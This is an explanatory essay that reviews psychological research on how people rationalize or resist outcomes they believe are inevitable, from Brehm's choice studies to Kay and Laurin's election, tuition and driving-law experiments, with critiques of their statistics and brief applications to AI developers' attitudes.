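# How people come to accept outcomes they think are inevitable, and what this means for AI builders

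## Five ways to respond to an outcome that seems inevitable

Anticipatory rationalization is the tendency to judge a future outcome more favorably because it now seems more likely. Social psychologists study it alongside other reactions to events that people believe they cannot stop, including resignation and open resistance. The research draws on work from the 1950s about how people come to like what they have already chosen. It is relevant to the argument that AI builders (the researchers, engineers and executives who develop the most capable AI systems) worry less about the dangers of advanced AI because they believe it is coming whatever anyone does.

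A smaller example makes the five responses easier to tell apart. In May, five residents of a town all dislike a proposal to build a chemical plant two miles away, and all think a serious leak is quite possible. In June they learn that the plant will certainly be built, because the regional authority has signed the contracts and no appeal remains. By July, a shopkeeper has come to think the plant is good for the town. An angler still thinks it is dangerous but does nothing, because he doesn't think anything he did would matter. A teacher who had only signed a petition now spends her evenings organizing a blockade, and she hates the plant more than she did in May. A retired clerk tells everyone that the authority knows what it is doing and had every right to decide. A nurse dislikes the plant as much as ever, but she has found out which chemicals it will store and has packed an evacuation bag.

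Perceived inevitability is the belief, true or not, that an outcome will happen whatever anyone does. The news leads all five toward this belief, but they respond to it differently.

The shopkeeper has rationalized. *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) uses that word for a range of mental processes that make something look more palatable to the person doing it. Because the plant does not exist yet, his rationalization is anticipatory, a kind that Kay, Jimenez and Jost tested in 2002. He rates an unwanted outcome as better once it seems likely, which is called a sweet lemon. The other form, sour grapes, is rating a wanted outcome as worse once it seems unlikely, as when a neighbor who had hoped for a park on the same site now says it would have been full of mosquitoes.

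The angler's reaction is fatalism, the belief that one's actions make no difference to an outcome, whether or not the outcome is good. It is easy to confuse with perceived inevitability, but a man can think himself powerless and still believe that a better-funded neighbor could win in court. He can also extend his fatalism from one outcome to another without noticing. Even if nobody can stop the plant, people may still be able to change what a leak would do to their own households.

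The teacher shows reactance, the urge to defend a threatened freedom, which people often express by valuing the freedom more. In *Explaining Social Behavior*, Jon Elster describes a 1966 experiment in which people ranked four records by attractiveness. The experimenters told one group that each person would receive a record at random the next day, and told another group that each person could choose one. The next day, everyone heard that the record they had ranked third was unavailable. People who had expected a random record now rated it lower, while those who had expected to choose rated it higher. Laurin and colleagues propose that people tend to rationalize absolute restrictions, meaning limits on freedom they believe are certain to take effect, and tend to show reactance when some doubt remains. If so, the teacher has probably found, or imagined, a gap in the authority's plans.

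The clerk's loyalty is an example of system justification, a proposed motive to see the social arrangements one lives under as fair and legitimate. Psychologists still argue over whether this motive exists. The nurse shows realistic adaptation. She accepts that the plant is coming, judges from the evidence how good or dangerous it is, and changes her plans. If a local welder justifies taking a job on the site by saying "if I don't do it, someone else will", he is using the replacement excuse, which is available only to people who help bring about the outcome.

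Three separate things can change here, and much confusion comes from treating them as one.

| Reaction | How good the plant seems | How dangerous it seems | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationalization (shopkeeper) | Better | May fall or stay the same | Usually stops objecting |
| Fatalism (angler) | As bad as before | As dangerous as before | Nothing |
| Reactance (teacher) | Worse | May rise | Fights harder |
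| System justification (clerk) | May improve, through trust in the authority | May fall, for the same reason | Defends the authority |
| Realistic adaptation (nurse) | As bad as before | Follows the evidence | Prepares |

The shopkeeper could welcome the extra customers and still expect a leak within ten years, so a study showing that people like an outcome more does not show that they fear it less. Anyone who only counts protesters would mistake the angler's silence for contentment. Risk concern here means how likely and how serious a person judges a danger to be, and how much the person wants done about it. The angler may score high on all of these and still stay at home. How strongly any of the five reacts should also depend on motivational involvement, which is how much the outcome matters to that person. For example, someone who lives two hundred miles away has little reason to accept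 the plant or fight it.

### Why anyone would come to like the plant

Rationalization is a kind of motivated reasoning. In *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) distinguish the goal of being accurate from a directional goal, which is the wish to reach a particular conclusion. A person can have both goals at once, and researchers usually call reasoning motivated when the directional goal is strong enough to outweigh the goal of being accurate.

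Its influence has limits. Kunda (1990), in *The case for motivated reasoning*, argued that people reach the conclusions they want only to the extent that they can build seemingly reasonable justifications for them. In Elster's example, a man who paid seventy-five dollars for a bad Broadway show cannot persuade himself that he paid forty, but he can usually find something to admire in the show and decide that this was what mattered. Similarly, the shopkeeper can hardly deny that the plant will store toxic chemicals, but he can choose how much weight to give the new customers. If this is right, people should find it easier to change their judgment of how good an outcome is than their judgment of plain facts, with their estimate of a leak's probability somewhere in between.

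The classic explanation of why he would want to like the plant at all is cognitive dissonance, a theory Leon Festinger set out in 1957. Dissonance is the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts, or of having acted against one's beliefs and desires. EBSCO's *Cognitive Dissonance Theory* quotes Festinger's comparison with hunger. Just as hunger leads people to seek food, dissonance leads them to seek consistency and to avoid information that would make the conflict worse. People can't change what they have already done, but they can change their beliefs and desires. Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, describes rationalization as rational action in reverse. Instead of working out what to do from his beliefs and desires, a rationalizer starts from what he has done and makes up the beliefs and desires that would have justified it.

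The standard experiment on how choices change preferences is older than Festinger's book. In Brehm's 1956 study, *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives*, 225 female students rated eight household articles, such as a toaster and a portable radio, on a scale from 1 to 8. Most then chose one of two articles to keep and rated all eight again. When the two articles had started out nearly equal and the students had also read product reports on both, the chosen one rose by 0.38 points and the rejected one fell by 0.41, after Brehm corrected for the drift that appears whenever people rate things twice. Lee and Holyoak (2024) describe the same sequence of rating, choosing and rating again as the standard method for studying such changes.

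Ratings are noisy, a flaw in the method that took decades to get proper attention. Suppose a student prefers the toaster but happens to rate it level with the radio. She will tend to choose the toaster and to rate it higher the second time, when she rates more carefully, so the gap grows although her liking never changed. This probably inflates the early results, but it does not explain all the later ones. Cushman cites an experiment in which people wrongly believed that they had made a subliminal choice between two holiday destinations, and came to prefer the one they thought they had picked. They had made no actual choice that could have revealed an existing preference. Johansson et al. (2013), studying choice blindness (people's failure to notice that an experimenter has swapped their choice), likewise found that people became more likely to choose faces they had initially rejected, and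 rated them as more attractive.

For the chemical plant, the most interesting number in Brehm's study is a zero. Thirty students received an article as a gift, without choosing it, and their corrected ratings of it did not move at all. The shopkeeper did not choose the plant either. So dissonance over one's own decisions, the best-studied engine of rationalization, may have nothing to work on in his case, and anticipatory rationalization needs evidence of its own. (The zero does not rule it out. The students liked their gifts to begin with and had nothing to make peace with.)

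### The fox and the grapes

Philosophers have approached the same topic through Aesop's fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and declares them sour. In *Sour Grapes*, Elster (1983) used the fable as the model of an adaptive preference, a desire that has adjusted to what is available. In the preface to the later edition, Richard Holton points out that the fable doesn't quite fit, because a fox who calls sweet grapes sour has a false belief. A fox with an adaptive preference in the strict sense would simply stop wanting grapes, which involves no factual mistake.

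The same distinction applies to the plant. A safety report could show that a shopkeeper is wrong to believe the chemicals are harmless, but it couldn't correct one who has merely stopped caring about the view over the river, because that isn't a factual mistake.

People's satisfaction with an outcome doesn't justify it if they are satisfied only because they adapted to it. In the chapter *Sour grapes*, Elster makes this objection to utilitarians, who judge social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. By that measure, the fox loses nothing when someone fences off the vine, since he thinks the grapes are sour anyway. But he thinks so only because he was never going to get them. If the residents' contentment in July proved that an authority was right to approve the plant, any authority could justify any project by first making it look unstoppable.

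Elster does not condemn all adjustment. He contrasts the fox with people who plan their own character by recognizing what is out of reach and deliberately cultivating wants they can satisfy. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, agrees that the two differ but thinks Elster never explains how. The difference cannot just be that one process is unconscious, because most preferences form unconsciously, including hunger and sleepiness. Colburn proposes that adaptive preferences depend on covert influence, meaning that their true explanation is one the person necessarily cannot be aware of. The fox could hardly keep finding the grapes sour if he told himself it was because they hang too high. But if the nurse also decided to give up river swimming and learn to like tennis, she could state her reason out loud and carry on.

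### Rationalization or learning?

People who change their minds after bad news may have learned something rather than rationalized. The test is whether the news gave them reason to think the outcome is better than they had thought, or only that it is more likely.

Suppose the shopkeeper gave the plant a 30 percent chance of being good for the town, and the authority approves 80 percent of good plants and 40 percent of bad ones. Approval is then evidence of quality, and by Bayes's rule his estimate should rise to 0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4), or about 46 percent. If he ends up at 75 percent, something besides the approval has influenced him. If the authority approves every plant, approval carries no information about quality and he should stay at 30 percent. The extra customers don't justify a higher estimate either, because he could have predicted them just as well in May.

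Real experiments seldom come with such numbers, so researchers have to design around the problem. Laurin and colleagues recognized that people who read that a law is certain to pass might infer that nobody objected to it, and that it was therefore probably a good law. In their second study, Americans read about a ban on using a phone while driving, either in the United States or in India. The content was otherwise the same, so readers should have been equally likely to infer from the law's certainty that it was sensible. But only those who read that the ban was certain to pass in the United States played down how much using a phone while driving mattered to them. This is a good control but not a perfect one, because Americans may also think their own legislature is a better judge of what American roads need.

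Two further difficulties are harder to resolve. Hutmacher and colleagues stress that people very often already believe what they want to be true, so a biased judgment may come from old beliefs with no motive involved. They cite an experiment that measured beliefs and wishes separately and found that both contributed. The second difficulty is that wishful thinking also leads people to rate the outcomes they like as more probable, and Elster notes evidence for effects in both directions. A survey showing that people who expect the plant also favor it therefore can't show whether the expectation led to the favor. Testing that requires changing how likely the plant seems and measuring whether people then like it more.

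Cushman would object that rationalizing can be a way of learning. An infant who instinctively backs away from a drop and then concludes that heights are dangerous has drawn a true belief from a reflex. The argument is plausible for people's own actions, because the instincts, habits and customs behind them can contain useful information. It applies poorly to the shopkeeper, who is adjusting to something an authority did.

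### Three statistical terms

Researchers test these ideas on groups. An interaction effect occurs when the effect of one thing depends on the level of another. In the first study by Laurin and colleagues, news that a cut in speed limits was certain made frequent drivers more favorable to the cut, while infrequent drivers' views stayed about the same. Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Small studies have low power, so they miss real effects and tend to overestimate the effects they do report. Researchers preregister a study by recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before they collect data, so that they cannot present a pattern they found by accident as a prediction.

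Elster shows why that last precaution matters with a study of mothers' practices and their children's later development. Of 552 correlations, 35 were statistically significant at the 5 percent level, when chance alone would produce about 28. He also warns that if half a group reacts one way and half the other, the average change can be zero even though everyone has changed. A pollster who visited the town in July could easily have averaged the shopkeeper with the teacher and reported that the news had made no difference.

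## Does an outcome seem better once it seems likely?

People tend to expect what they want. McGuire (1960) found an average correlation of .40 between how true and how desirable people rated 48 propositions. Eiser and Eiser (1975) found an average correlation of .54 between the estimated probability and the desirability of 39 possible future events. For the 1980 presidential election, Granberg and Brent (1983) found an average correlation of .51 between preferring Ronald Reagan or Jimmy Carter and expecting him to win. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002) collected these figures in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* and pointed out that none of them shows which judgment influences the other.

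Correlations run from -1 to 1, and values around .5 are high for psychology. But several processes could produce a correlation that high. Some Reagan voters may have thought he would win because they wanted him to, which is wishful thinking. Others may have come to like him more because he seemed to be winning, which is rationalization. A voter in a solidly Republican suburb could also have liked Reagan for his tax policy and expected him to win because every lawn on her street had his sign on it, in which case neither judgment affected the other.

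Surveys from before and after an election help a little, because they show whether people's views changed after the result. Granberg and Nanneman (1986) found that immediately after Reagan's 1980 victory, voters liked him more and Carter less. Beasley and Joslyn (2001) found that people whose candidate had lost came to rate the winner higher and their own candidate lower. Gilbert and colleagues (1998) found that Democrats rated George W. Bush more favorably after he beat Ann Richards in the 1994 race for governor of Texas than they had before the vote. But Kay and colleagues note that press coverage and the candidates' behavior could account for such changes. For example, a Texas Democrat might have heard Bush give a more gracious victory speech than she expected.

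### A postulate, a null result and a lottery

McGuire and McGuire (1991) proposed that people cope with future events by adjusting how desirable they think an event is to match how likely they think it is. They called this the rationalization postulate. It is part of a broader theory of "thought systems", which McGuire (1990) describes in *Dynamic Operations of Thought Systems*. A thought system consists of an event that might happen to a person and what comes to mind when the person thinks about it, mostly its causes and consequences. If one belief in the system changes, the others should adjust. For example, someone who becomes surer that her office will move to the suburbs should think of more good things the move would bring, such as free parking, and more bad things it would spare her, such as street noise.

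The postulate is simple enough to write as an equation. If D is how desirable an outcome seems and L is how likely it seems, then

change in D = b × change in L

where b is positive for wanted and unwanted outcomes alike, so the postulate predicts both sour grapes and sweet lemons. Wishful thinking has the same form with the two terms swapped, so that change in L = c × change in D. The McGuires allowed for both processes.

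A survey correlation mixes b with c. To isolate b, McGuire ran an experiment in 1960. When he changed people's belief that a proposition was true, they rated it as more desirable. They also raised their ratings of a logically related proposition, though by less. He did not test sweet lemons and sour grapes separately, but the McGuires looked at both in 1991. They asked people to list the desirable and undesirable consequences of attractive and unattractive events, and found no evidence of rationalization for either kind.

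Kay and colleagues suspect that the participants didn't care enough about the events. One was a substantial rise in admission prices for major sports events, and an undergraduate who never goes to a game has no reason to come to accept it. Their guess is reasonable, but it should be tested in an experiment that varies how much participants care, because anyone can explain away a failed prediction afterward by saying the participants didn't care enough.

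Pyszczynski (1982) ran an experiment with a lottery. People who believed they had a good chance of winning found the prize more attractive than people who believed their chance was poor, but only when the prize was large. He concluded that people avoid disappointment by devaluing good things they probably won't get.

A lottery is a clean test because the odds in a random draw carry no information about how good the prize is. Someone who learns that she will probably lose has no new reason to think less of the prize. But even the small prize was desirable, so the experiment provides little evidence about sweet lemons, where people come to like an unpleasant outcome. Kay and colleagues also noticed that the large prize was both more attractive and more motivating than the small one. If people rationalized because of the motivation rather than the attractiveness, they should rationalize a large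 punishment too.

### Five forecasts of one election

In the week before the presidential election of November 7, 2000, the researchers approached 288 people at San Francisco airport, at a shopping mall in Palo Alto and on the Stanford campus. Of these, 115 were Democrats, 83 were Republicans and 88 were independent, undecided or otherwise nonpartisan. Two did not give an affiliation.

Each person received a short questionnaire about a group of expert analysts who had supposedly predicted the last four presidential elections to within 1 percent. The researchers invented five versions of the analysts' new forecast: Al Gore winning by 51 percent to 43, Gore winning by 49 to 45, a tie at 47, Bush winning by 49 to 45, and Bush winning by 51 to 43. People then rated how desirable a Gore presidency and a Bush presidency would be for them, on scales from 1 to 9.

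Wishful thinking cannot explain why people who read different forecasts gave different ratings, because a Democrat's hopes could not affect which forecast she read. Kay and colleagues also compared their theory's predictions about the ratings with those of several other theories. In a bandwagon effect, people move toward the candidate who is ahead, and those with no prior commitment should move most. In an underdog effect, people move toward the candidate who is behind. Elster and Loewenstein (1992) proposed that people savor good events that seem likely and dread bad ones, which would make a hated candidate seem worse as he pulled ahead. Theories of conflict between groups also imply that partisans under threat will disparage the other side.

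| Theory | A Democrat reads that Bush will win | A nonpartisan reads the same forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalization | Bush seems better and Gore seems worse | Little change |
| Bandwagon effect | Bush seems better | Bush seems better, by a larger amount |
| Underdog effect | Gore seems better | Gore seems better |
| Dread, or group conflict | Bush seems worse | Little change |

The ratings mostly followed the first row. Republicans rated Bush higher as his chances improved and lower as they worsened. They also rated Gore higher as his chances improved. Democrats thought less of a Gore presidency when it seemed less likely. They also thought slightly better of a Bush presidency when it seemed more likely, but that trend fell just short of statistical significance (p = .07). Nonpartisans showed no reliable trend for either candidate.

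The main statistical test is for an interaction, meaning that the forecast's effect on ratings depended on the reader's party. An F statistic compares the differences between groups with the differences among people inside each group, and the p value is the probability of getting an F at least that large by chance alone. The interaction was F(8, 271) = 2.14 (p < .05) for both candidates' ratings combined, but for Gore alone it was 1.84, which is not significant at the conventional .05 level. The evidence that partisans rationalized and nonpartisans did not is therefore fairly weak, even though some of the trends among partisans were strong.

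The forecasts also mattered much less than party loyalty. Republicans still rated Bush far higher than Democrats did. Based on the F values, party accounts for about 40 percent of the variation in ratings of each candidate, setting aside the study's other factors, while the forecast accounts for 4 to 6 percent.

It is less clear whether perceived likelihood caused even this small shift, because someone who reads that Gore will get 51 percent of the vote learns that he is popular as well as likely to win. Kay and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their best reply is that a bandwagon effect should have been strongest among nonpartisans, whose views hardly changed. But only about 18 nonpartisans read each forecast, too few to rule out a modest bandwagon effect.

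The forecasts differed more in the margin of victory than in its likelihood. A reader who trusted the experts to be right within 1 percent should already have considered a Bush win nearly certain at 49 to 45, so a forecast of 51 to 43 could hardly make it more likely. The researchers did not report asking these respondents how likely they thought either victory was, so nobody can check whether belief rose in even steps across the five versions.

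The researchers assumed that nonpartisans cared less about the result, but admitted that this may have been wrong. Some may have cared a great deal about a third-party candidate who could not win. Many people also filled in the survey face to face, so some may have adjusted their answers to make a good impression.

### Raising and cutting tuition

The second study was meant to fix these problems. Its participants were 203 Stanford students in an introductory psychology class, who all answered anonymously and at the same time. Each read one of 12 versions of a statement saying that the university's trustees, judging by national trends and Stanford's economic situation, saw a 20, 50 or 80 percent chance of a certain change in tuition over the next three years. The change was an increase or a decrease, and either very large or small. Students then rated how desirable the change would be for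 them personally, on a scale from 1 to 15.

Here the researchers varied involvement directly by changing how much money was at stake. They also attributed the likelihood estimate to the trustees, so a student who read "80 percent" learned nothing about what other students wanted. Including increases as well as decreases let them look for sweet lemons among students who stood to pay more.

Students rated large tuition increases and decreases as more desirable when they were more likely. Ratings of small changes showed no such trend (interaction between likelihood and involvement, F(2, 191) = 5.82, p < .005). There was no detectable difference in this pattern between increases and decreases (F = 0.32, p = .73), but with groups this small, the test could easily have missed one.

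A student who read that a large increase was 80 percent likely therefore tended to mind it less than one who read that it was 20 percent likely, though both could still dislike paying more. A student who read that a large decrease was unlikely tended to rate it less favorably than one who read that it was likely. The likelihood-by-involvement interaction accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in ratings, by the same calculation as before, compared with about 60 percent for whether tuition went up or down.

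If this result is right, it improves on Pyszczynski's explanation that people protect themselves from disappointment. A student who expects a tuition increase is getting used to a cost rather than preparing to lose a prize she hoped for. The result would also explain why the McGuires found no effect, since few people had much at stake in the price of sports tickets.

Kay and colleagues are more tentative about the mechanism. They suggest that when an outcome matters to someone, the person's beliefs about it are more tightly connected, so a change in one has a larger effect on the others. They don't claim that students consciously decided to feel better about a large increase. Neither study tested this explanation. Participants only rated outcomes, and the researchers did not ask which consequences they had thought of.

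AI builders' careers and often their savings depend on advanced AI, so if involvement increases rationalization, they should rationalize its arrival more than people with little at stake. But unlike the students, who had no part in setting tuition, AI builders help produce the outcome they are judging.

### How far to trust the tuition study

With 203 students and 12 versions, each version had only about 17 readers, or closer to 15 for the large decrease. Comparing two groups of 17 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference is at least about one standard deviation, and psychologists usually call 0.8 a large effect. In groups this small, two students who had argued with their parents about money that morning could noticeably shift the average. As the first section explained, small studies that do find an effect also tend to exaggerate it.

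It isn't clear that students believed the percentages either. The researchers tested this on a separate group of 183 Stanford students, because they worried that asking the main participants would make them suspicious. These students rated the outcome's likelihood on a 9-point scale, averaging 4.26 if they had read "20 percent", 4.63 for "50 percent" and 6.00 for "80 percent". The study therefore effectively compared one fairly likely condition with two that students found almost equally doubtful, so it can't show whether desirability rises smoothly with likelihood, as the McGuires' equation implies.

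Students were also much readier to believe that tuition would increase than that it would decrease. Their average likelihood ratings were 6.24 for an increase and 3.64 for a decrease, a bigger gap than the one between students told 20 percent and students told 80 percent. If the two effects simply add up, students who read that an increase had a 20 percent chance rated it at about 5.6, while students who read that a decrease had an 80 percent chance rated it at about 4.7. "80 percent likely" is therefore a poor description of what students thought about a tuition cut. The experiment is still useful, because the stated percentages shifted belief by similar amounts for increases and decreases.

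The involvement check has a similar weakness. Students rated their involvement at 6.53 out of 9 for very large changes and 5.41 for very small ones, so even the changes meant to be uninvolving scored above the middle of the scale. The researchers also acknowledge that, because they varied involvement by varying the amount of money, they could not separate the effect of caring about an outcome from the effect of its size. A better test would give everyone the same tuition increase and compare students who pay their own fees with students on full scholarships.

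Some of the statistics also need checking against the publisher's copy. In a scanned reprint that circulates online, the trend for Democrats rating Bush appears as F(1, 110) = 16.83 with p = .07, but an F that large would give a p value far below .001. An F of 1.36 from the tuition study appears with a p value below .001, but an F that small would give a p value of about .25. Scanning may have garbled a digit in either case.

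Another number in the same copy also looks wrong: the F of 37.75 for the trend in the large-change groups for tuition decreases. The F for the small-change groups is 0.25. If the groups were similar in size and spread, two trends that different would produce an interaction of about 8 or more, but the reported interaction is 3.04. The 3.04 is probably right. It and the matching figure for tuition increases, 3.28, add up to 6.32, which is about as close as it should be to 6.14, the sum of the two corresponding tests for the whole sample (5.82 and 0.32). The overall result therefore fits with the rest of the analysis, and the 37.75 is best ignored unless the publisher's copy confirms it.

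### Students may have learned something from the odds

Even if the statistics were perfect, the tuition study's results could be explained without rationalization. The trustees' estimate supposedly reflected Stanford's economic situation. A student who read that a large increase was likely could reasonably conclude that the university was short of money, and that the increase would pay for things she needed.

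Suppose a student thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Stanford badly needs the money when the trustees call an increase unlikely, and a 70 percent chance when they call it likely. Suppose also that if Stanford does need the money, a large increase would be worth 10 points to her education and a small one 1 point. Hearing that the increase is likely rather than unlikely would then raise the expected benefit of a large increase by 4 points (0.4 × 10), but that of a small one by only 0.4, which is hard to detect on a 15-point scale. Her ratings would show the same interaction between likelihood and involvement, even though she had only drawn sensible conclusions. The same reasoning applies to tuition decreases. If the trustees think a large cut is unlikely, Stanford probably can't afford one, and a student might worry about what it would do to her classes.

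Kay and colleagues asked each student how desirable the change would be for them personally. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because students also suffer when their university runs short of money. Laurin and colleagues later addressed the same problem by comparing a ban on phone use by drivers in the United States with one in India.

The inference explanation fits the other experiments less well. In the election study, people without a party had the most to learn from an expert forecast but changed their views the least. In Pyszczynski's lottery, people could learn nothing about the prize from the odds. Popularity, the main rival explanation in the election study, cannot explain the tuition results, because the students learned nothing about one another's opinions. Someone who rejects rationalization therefore has to use more than one explanation for the three experiments,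 or attribute some of the findings to chance, which is a serious possibility with samples this small.

A better experiment would use a lottery. A university could tell students that a random draw will decide whether it raises a fee, and give different groups different odds. Students would then have no reason to infer from a high probability that the increase was necessary. If those who faced an 80 percent chance still minded the increase less than those who faced a 20 percent chance, it would be much harder to dispute that they were rationalizing.

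### How likely does an outcome have to be?

Neither the election study nor the tuition study seems to have a published direct replication. *Sour Grapes and Sweet Lemons* (Jost, Jimenez and Kay, 2001), a working paper, reports on the same 288 election respondents, so it isn't separate evidence. Both original studies also date from before psychologists began to preregister their analyses. A large preregistered repeat of the election study would be easy to run before any close election, and it could ask people how likely they thought each result was.

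*Inaugurating Rationalization* describes three later field studies, one of them preregistered, on what happens when an expected change takes effect. In one of them, San Franciscans rationalized a ban on plastic water bottles more once it was in force. The author accepts that people rationalize changes they expect, but found that they do it more when the change arrives. This comparison differs from the one in the tuition study. The San Franciscans already knew the ban was coming, so the news that it was likely can't explain the increase after it began. Anyone who measures attitudes only beforehand may miss a good part of the eventual adjustment.

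Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues (2011), in *When to Fire*, raise a more direct doubt. They told students at the University of Virginia that another student would choose either them or someone else for a hypothetical date. A computer program then gave each student a 12 or 88 percent chance of being chosen. While waiting for the answer, the students spent five minutes reading about the potential date's good and bad habits.

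The students with poor odds spent no more time on the unflattering information than those with good odds, though we would expect them to look for faults if people rationalize whatever is likely. Among students who gave their opinions without learning the result, those with poor odds rated the date and the importance of winning slightly higher, at 4.44 against 4.25 on a 7-point scale, a difference that could be due to chance. When Wilson and colleagues used odds of 1.5 and 98.5 percent in a later experiment, students did change their view of the date before hearing the decision. With the more moderate odds, they changed it only after learning the outcome.

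This is hard to reconcile with the tuition study, in which 80 percent was apparently enough. A hypothetical date may matter less than several years of higher fees. The students may also not have fully believed the computer's odds. When asked how much they had expected to win, those with an 88 percent chance averaged only 4.39 on a 7-point scale, and those with a 12 percent chance averaged 3.21. Or the tuition result may be due more to inference or luck than to rationalization.

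The result with extreme odds also has an alternative explanation. People tend to like those who like them, and a 98.5 percent chance of being chosen is a strong sign of being liked. A student with a 1.5 percent chance could reasonably conclude that they and the other person were a poor match. The odds in a random draw would not have provided this information about the other person.

Wilson and colleagues offer a sensible reason why people might wait to make peace with an outcome. Doing so early softens the blow if the outcome happens, but it can spoil a pleasant surprise if it doesn't. They imagine an employee who expects to be laid off and spends six months belittling her company, then becomes its vice president. Suppose that spoiling good news hurts her ten times as much as a head start on bad news helps her. Starting early then makes sense only if the layoff is more than about 91 percent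 likely (10 ÷ 11), so she would wait at 88 percent and start at 98.5. If spoiling good news hurt only three times as much, the threshold would fall to 75 percent, and someone facing an 80 percent chance of a tuition increase would already have begun. The ratios are invented, and people need not work this out consciously, but the reasoning shows why near-certainty could matter so much, since someone who is sure of an outcome has almost nothing to lose by accepting it early.

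## When people accept a certain outcome and when they resist it

People often resist a loss they expect if it isn't yet final. Jack Brehm, who ran the experiment with the toaster and the radio, set out the main account of this in *A Theory of Psychological Reactance* (1966). He argued that people feel an urge to defend a freedom only if they believed they had it, and that the urge is stronger the more the freedom matters to them.

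Suppose an office manager plans to ban eating lunch at desks. One employee might eat at her desk in plain view. Another might complain about the manager. A third, who used to go out most days, might come to value eating at his desk more because the manager threatened his freedom to do it. A new employee who always assumed she had to eat in the canteen has no freedom to lose, so she shouldn't react.

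If the third employee rationalizes instead, he should think less of desk lunches as the ban becomes more likely, like the fox with the grapes. Reactance and rationalization therefore predict opposite changes in how people rate the same thing, so researchers can test the two ideas against each other. *Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026) counts five overlapping waves of research on reactance since 1966, including work in clinical psychology and communication. But as Laurin and colleagues point out, for decades psychologists did not try to reconcile the findings on reactance with those on rationalization, although they seem to contradict each other.

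### When a law is certain and when it only seems likely

Laurin and colleagues noticed that the two groups of researchers had mostly studied different situations. In most rationalization experiments, people judge something that has already happened or definitely will, whereas in most reactance experiments, they can get around the restriction. For example, someone who can't get a record from the experimenter can buy it in a shop, and someone who reads a bossy health leaflet can ignore it.

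This fits their proposal about absolute restrictions. An absolute restriction has to be complete and permanent as well as certain. In one of their examples, a ban on driving by senior citizens would not be absolute if it exempted some of them, if it still needed approval, if the police would struggle to enforce it, or if opponents might get it repealed.

In the first study, 76 undergraduates read online that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. One group read nothing else. Another group also read that their government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely come into effect. A third group read that the law would come into effect if a majority of officials voted for it, and that they probably would. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they supported lower limits and how much the limits would annoy them.

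Compared with students who read only about the experts, those who thought the law was certain supported lower limits more (β = 0.26, p = .04), while those who thought it still needed a vote supported them less (β = −0.18, p = .06). β is a standardized regression coefficient. With three groups of equal size, dividing it by 0.47 gives the difference between two groups in standard deviations, so certainty raised support by about 0.55 standard deviations and the pending vote lowered it by about 0.4.

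Nearly all of this effect came from students who drove often. Among them, the coefficients were 0.41 for the certain law and −0.40 for the pending one, which puts the two groups about 1.7 standard deviations apart, close to the difference in height between men and women. It seems unlikely that a sentence about a vote could change opinions that much. With about 25 students in each group, the true difference is probably much smaller.

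One of the figures also looks wrong. Both comparisons use the same control group, so their standard errors (the coefficient divided by its t value) should be almost equal, but they are 0.12 for the certain law and 0.09 for the pending one. If the pending law's coefficient of −0.18 is right, its p value should be about .15 rather than .06. If its published t value of 1.95 is right instead, the coefficient should be about −0.24.

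The second study was larger, with 258 American adults in eight groups, and compared a phone ban in the United States with one in India. Some people read only about the dangers of phoning while driving in one of the two countries, and the others also read about a government plan to ban it. Those who read about the plan were told either that the ban was certain, that there was a "quite small" chance officials would vote it down, or that there was a "reasonable" chance they would. Everyone then rated how important it was to them to use a phone while driving and how much they would mind being unable to.

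As the first section described, certainty about the ban made people play down the value of phoning, but only when the ban was to apply in the United States. Readers who thought an American ban was likely but not certain valued phoning more than those who read about a likely ban in India, even when officials had only a small chance of stopping the ban. The overall interaction was strong (F(3, 250) = 8.24, p < .001).

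However, the published p values for the individual comparisons are too small. A test that compares two groups has one degree of freedom between groups, but the researchers list three for each of these comparisons. The F values themselves seem correct, because combining them gives about 7.1 for the overall test among people who read about the United States, close to the reported 7.26. With the right degrees of freedom, the p values for the comparisons with no ban rise from .02 to about .06 for a certain American ban, from .04 to about .10 for a very likely one, and from .001 to about .02 for a somewhat likely one.

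The most important comparison here still holds up. Assuming the groups were equal in size, Americans who read that the ban was certain and those who read that it was very likely differed by about 0.9 standard deviations (p < .001). The study provides only modest evidence that both groups moved away from where people started. Certainty may have made people care less about phoning, a pending vote may have made them care more, or both.

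Laurin and colleagues don't think certainty always brings acceptance. They imagine the American government announcing that the state will arrange all marriages, and suspect that people would find this too sudden or abhorrent to rationalize. They also suggest that what people believe about a restriction may matter much more than how certain it really is. A driver who doubts that police will ever stop anyone for using a phone might treat even a signed ban on it as unsettled.

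### Why an 80 percent chance was enough at Stanford

In the tuition study, students were less bothered by an 80 percent chance of a large tuition increase than by a 20 percent chance. Drivers in Laurin's study, however, resisted a law after reading that officials would probably pass it. The experiments differed in more than the stated odds.

| | Tuition study | Driving studies |
|---|---|---|
| What was at stake | The price of a degree | Something people were used to doing |
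| What was still open | Whether the trustees' forecast would come true | Whether officials would vote for the law |
| Comparison group | Students who read lower odds | People who read about no new law |
| Effect of a likely outcome | More favorable ratings | Less favorable ratings |

The students may not have seen tuition as a matter of freedom. They never had any say over what Stanford charged, so an increase would cost them money without taking away a choice, whereas drivers decide for themselves whether to answer the phone. This would also explain why Kay and colleagues found a similar pattern for tuition cuts, which don't threaten anyone's freedom.

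If this explanation is right, reactance should be less common among AI builders than among people whose work AI systems might replace. A screenwriter may feel that she is losing the freedom to earn a living as she chooses. A researcher who develops the systems has less freedom at stake, so the tuition study is probably a better guide to his reaction than the driving studies. Even so, he may think advanced AI is likely without having accepted it.

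Another possibility is that people resist when they think someone can still change the decision. Before a vote, opponents know the date and which officials to write to. The trustees' forecast supposedly rested on national trends and the university's finances, and students can't change national trends by lobbying. But the researchers didn't give the drivers any way to influence the vote either, so this explanation only works if imagining that the vote could fail is enough to make people resist.

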